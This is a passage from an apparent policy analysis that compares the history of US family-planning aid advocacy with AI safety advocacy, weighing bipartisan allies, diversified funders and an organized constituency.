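| Work in several arenas | Fairly strong | Congress kept most of the aid going after the White House turned away in 1984 | In 2025 the administration did not spend what Congress had provided |
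| Keep allies in both parties | Moderate | Republican senators limited the damage in the 1990s, and the program ended after almost all such allies had gone | Advocates may have had no means of keeping them |
| Build an organized constituency | Suggestive | The anti-abortion movement used one to win over a party | The population movement never had one |

Having friends in both parties helped most clearly under George W. Bush. He restored the abortion rule, but his budget requests stayed between $425 million and $450 million for his first five years, and PAI credits Secretary of State Colin Powell with enforcing that understanding. It is harder to say how advocates could have kept such friends, because anti-abortion voters had become very important to the Republican Party. Advocates who tried harder to be bipartisan would have faced the same obstacle. AI has not yet divided the parties in this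 way, so AI safety advocates still have bipartisan support to protect. De Simone of PauseAI US says polarization is the outcome his group most wants to avoid.

Having more funders may also help AI safety less than it helped IPPF. IPPF's new donors were governments with separate budgets, so one could give more while another gave less. Many of the new AI safety donors would lose money at the same time if AI share prices fell.

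An organized constituency could also make it harder to keep allies in both parties. The anti-abortion movement's members won over Republicans but alienated Democrats. If voters angry about AI come to be mostly Democrats, advocates who organize them could gain a friendly Congress but lose their chance to be heard by a Republican president.
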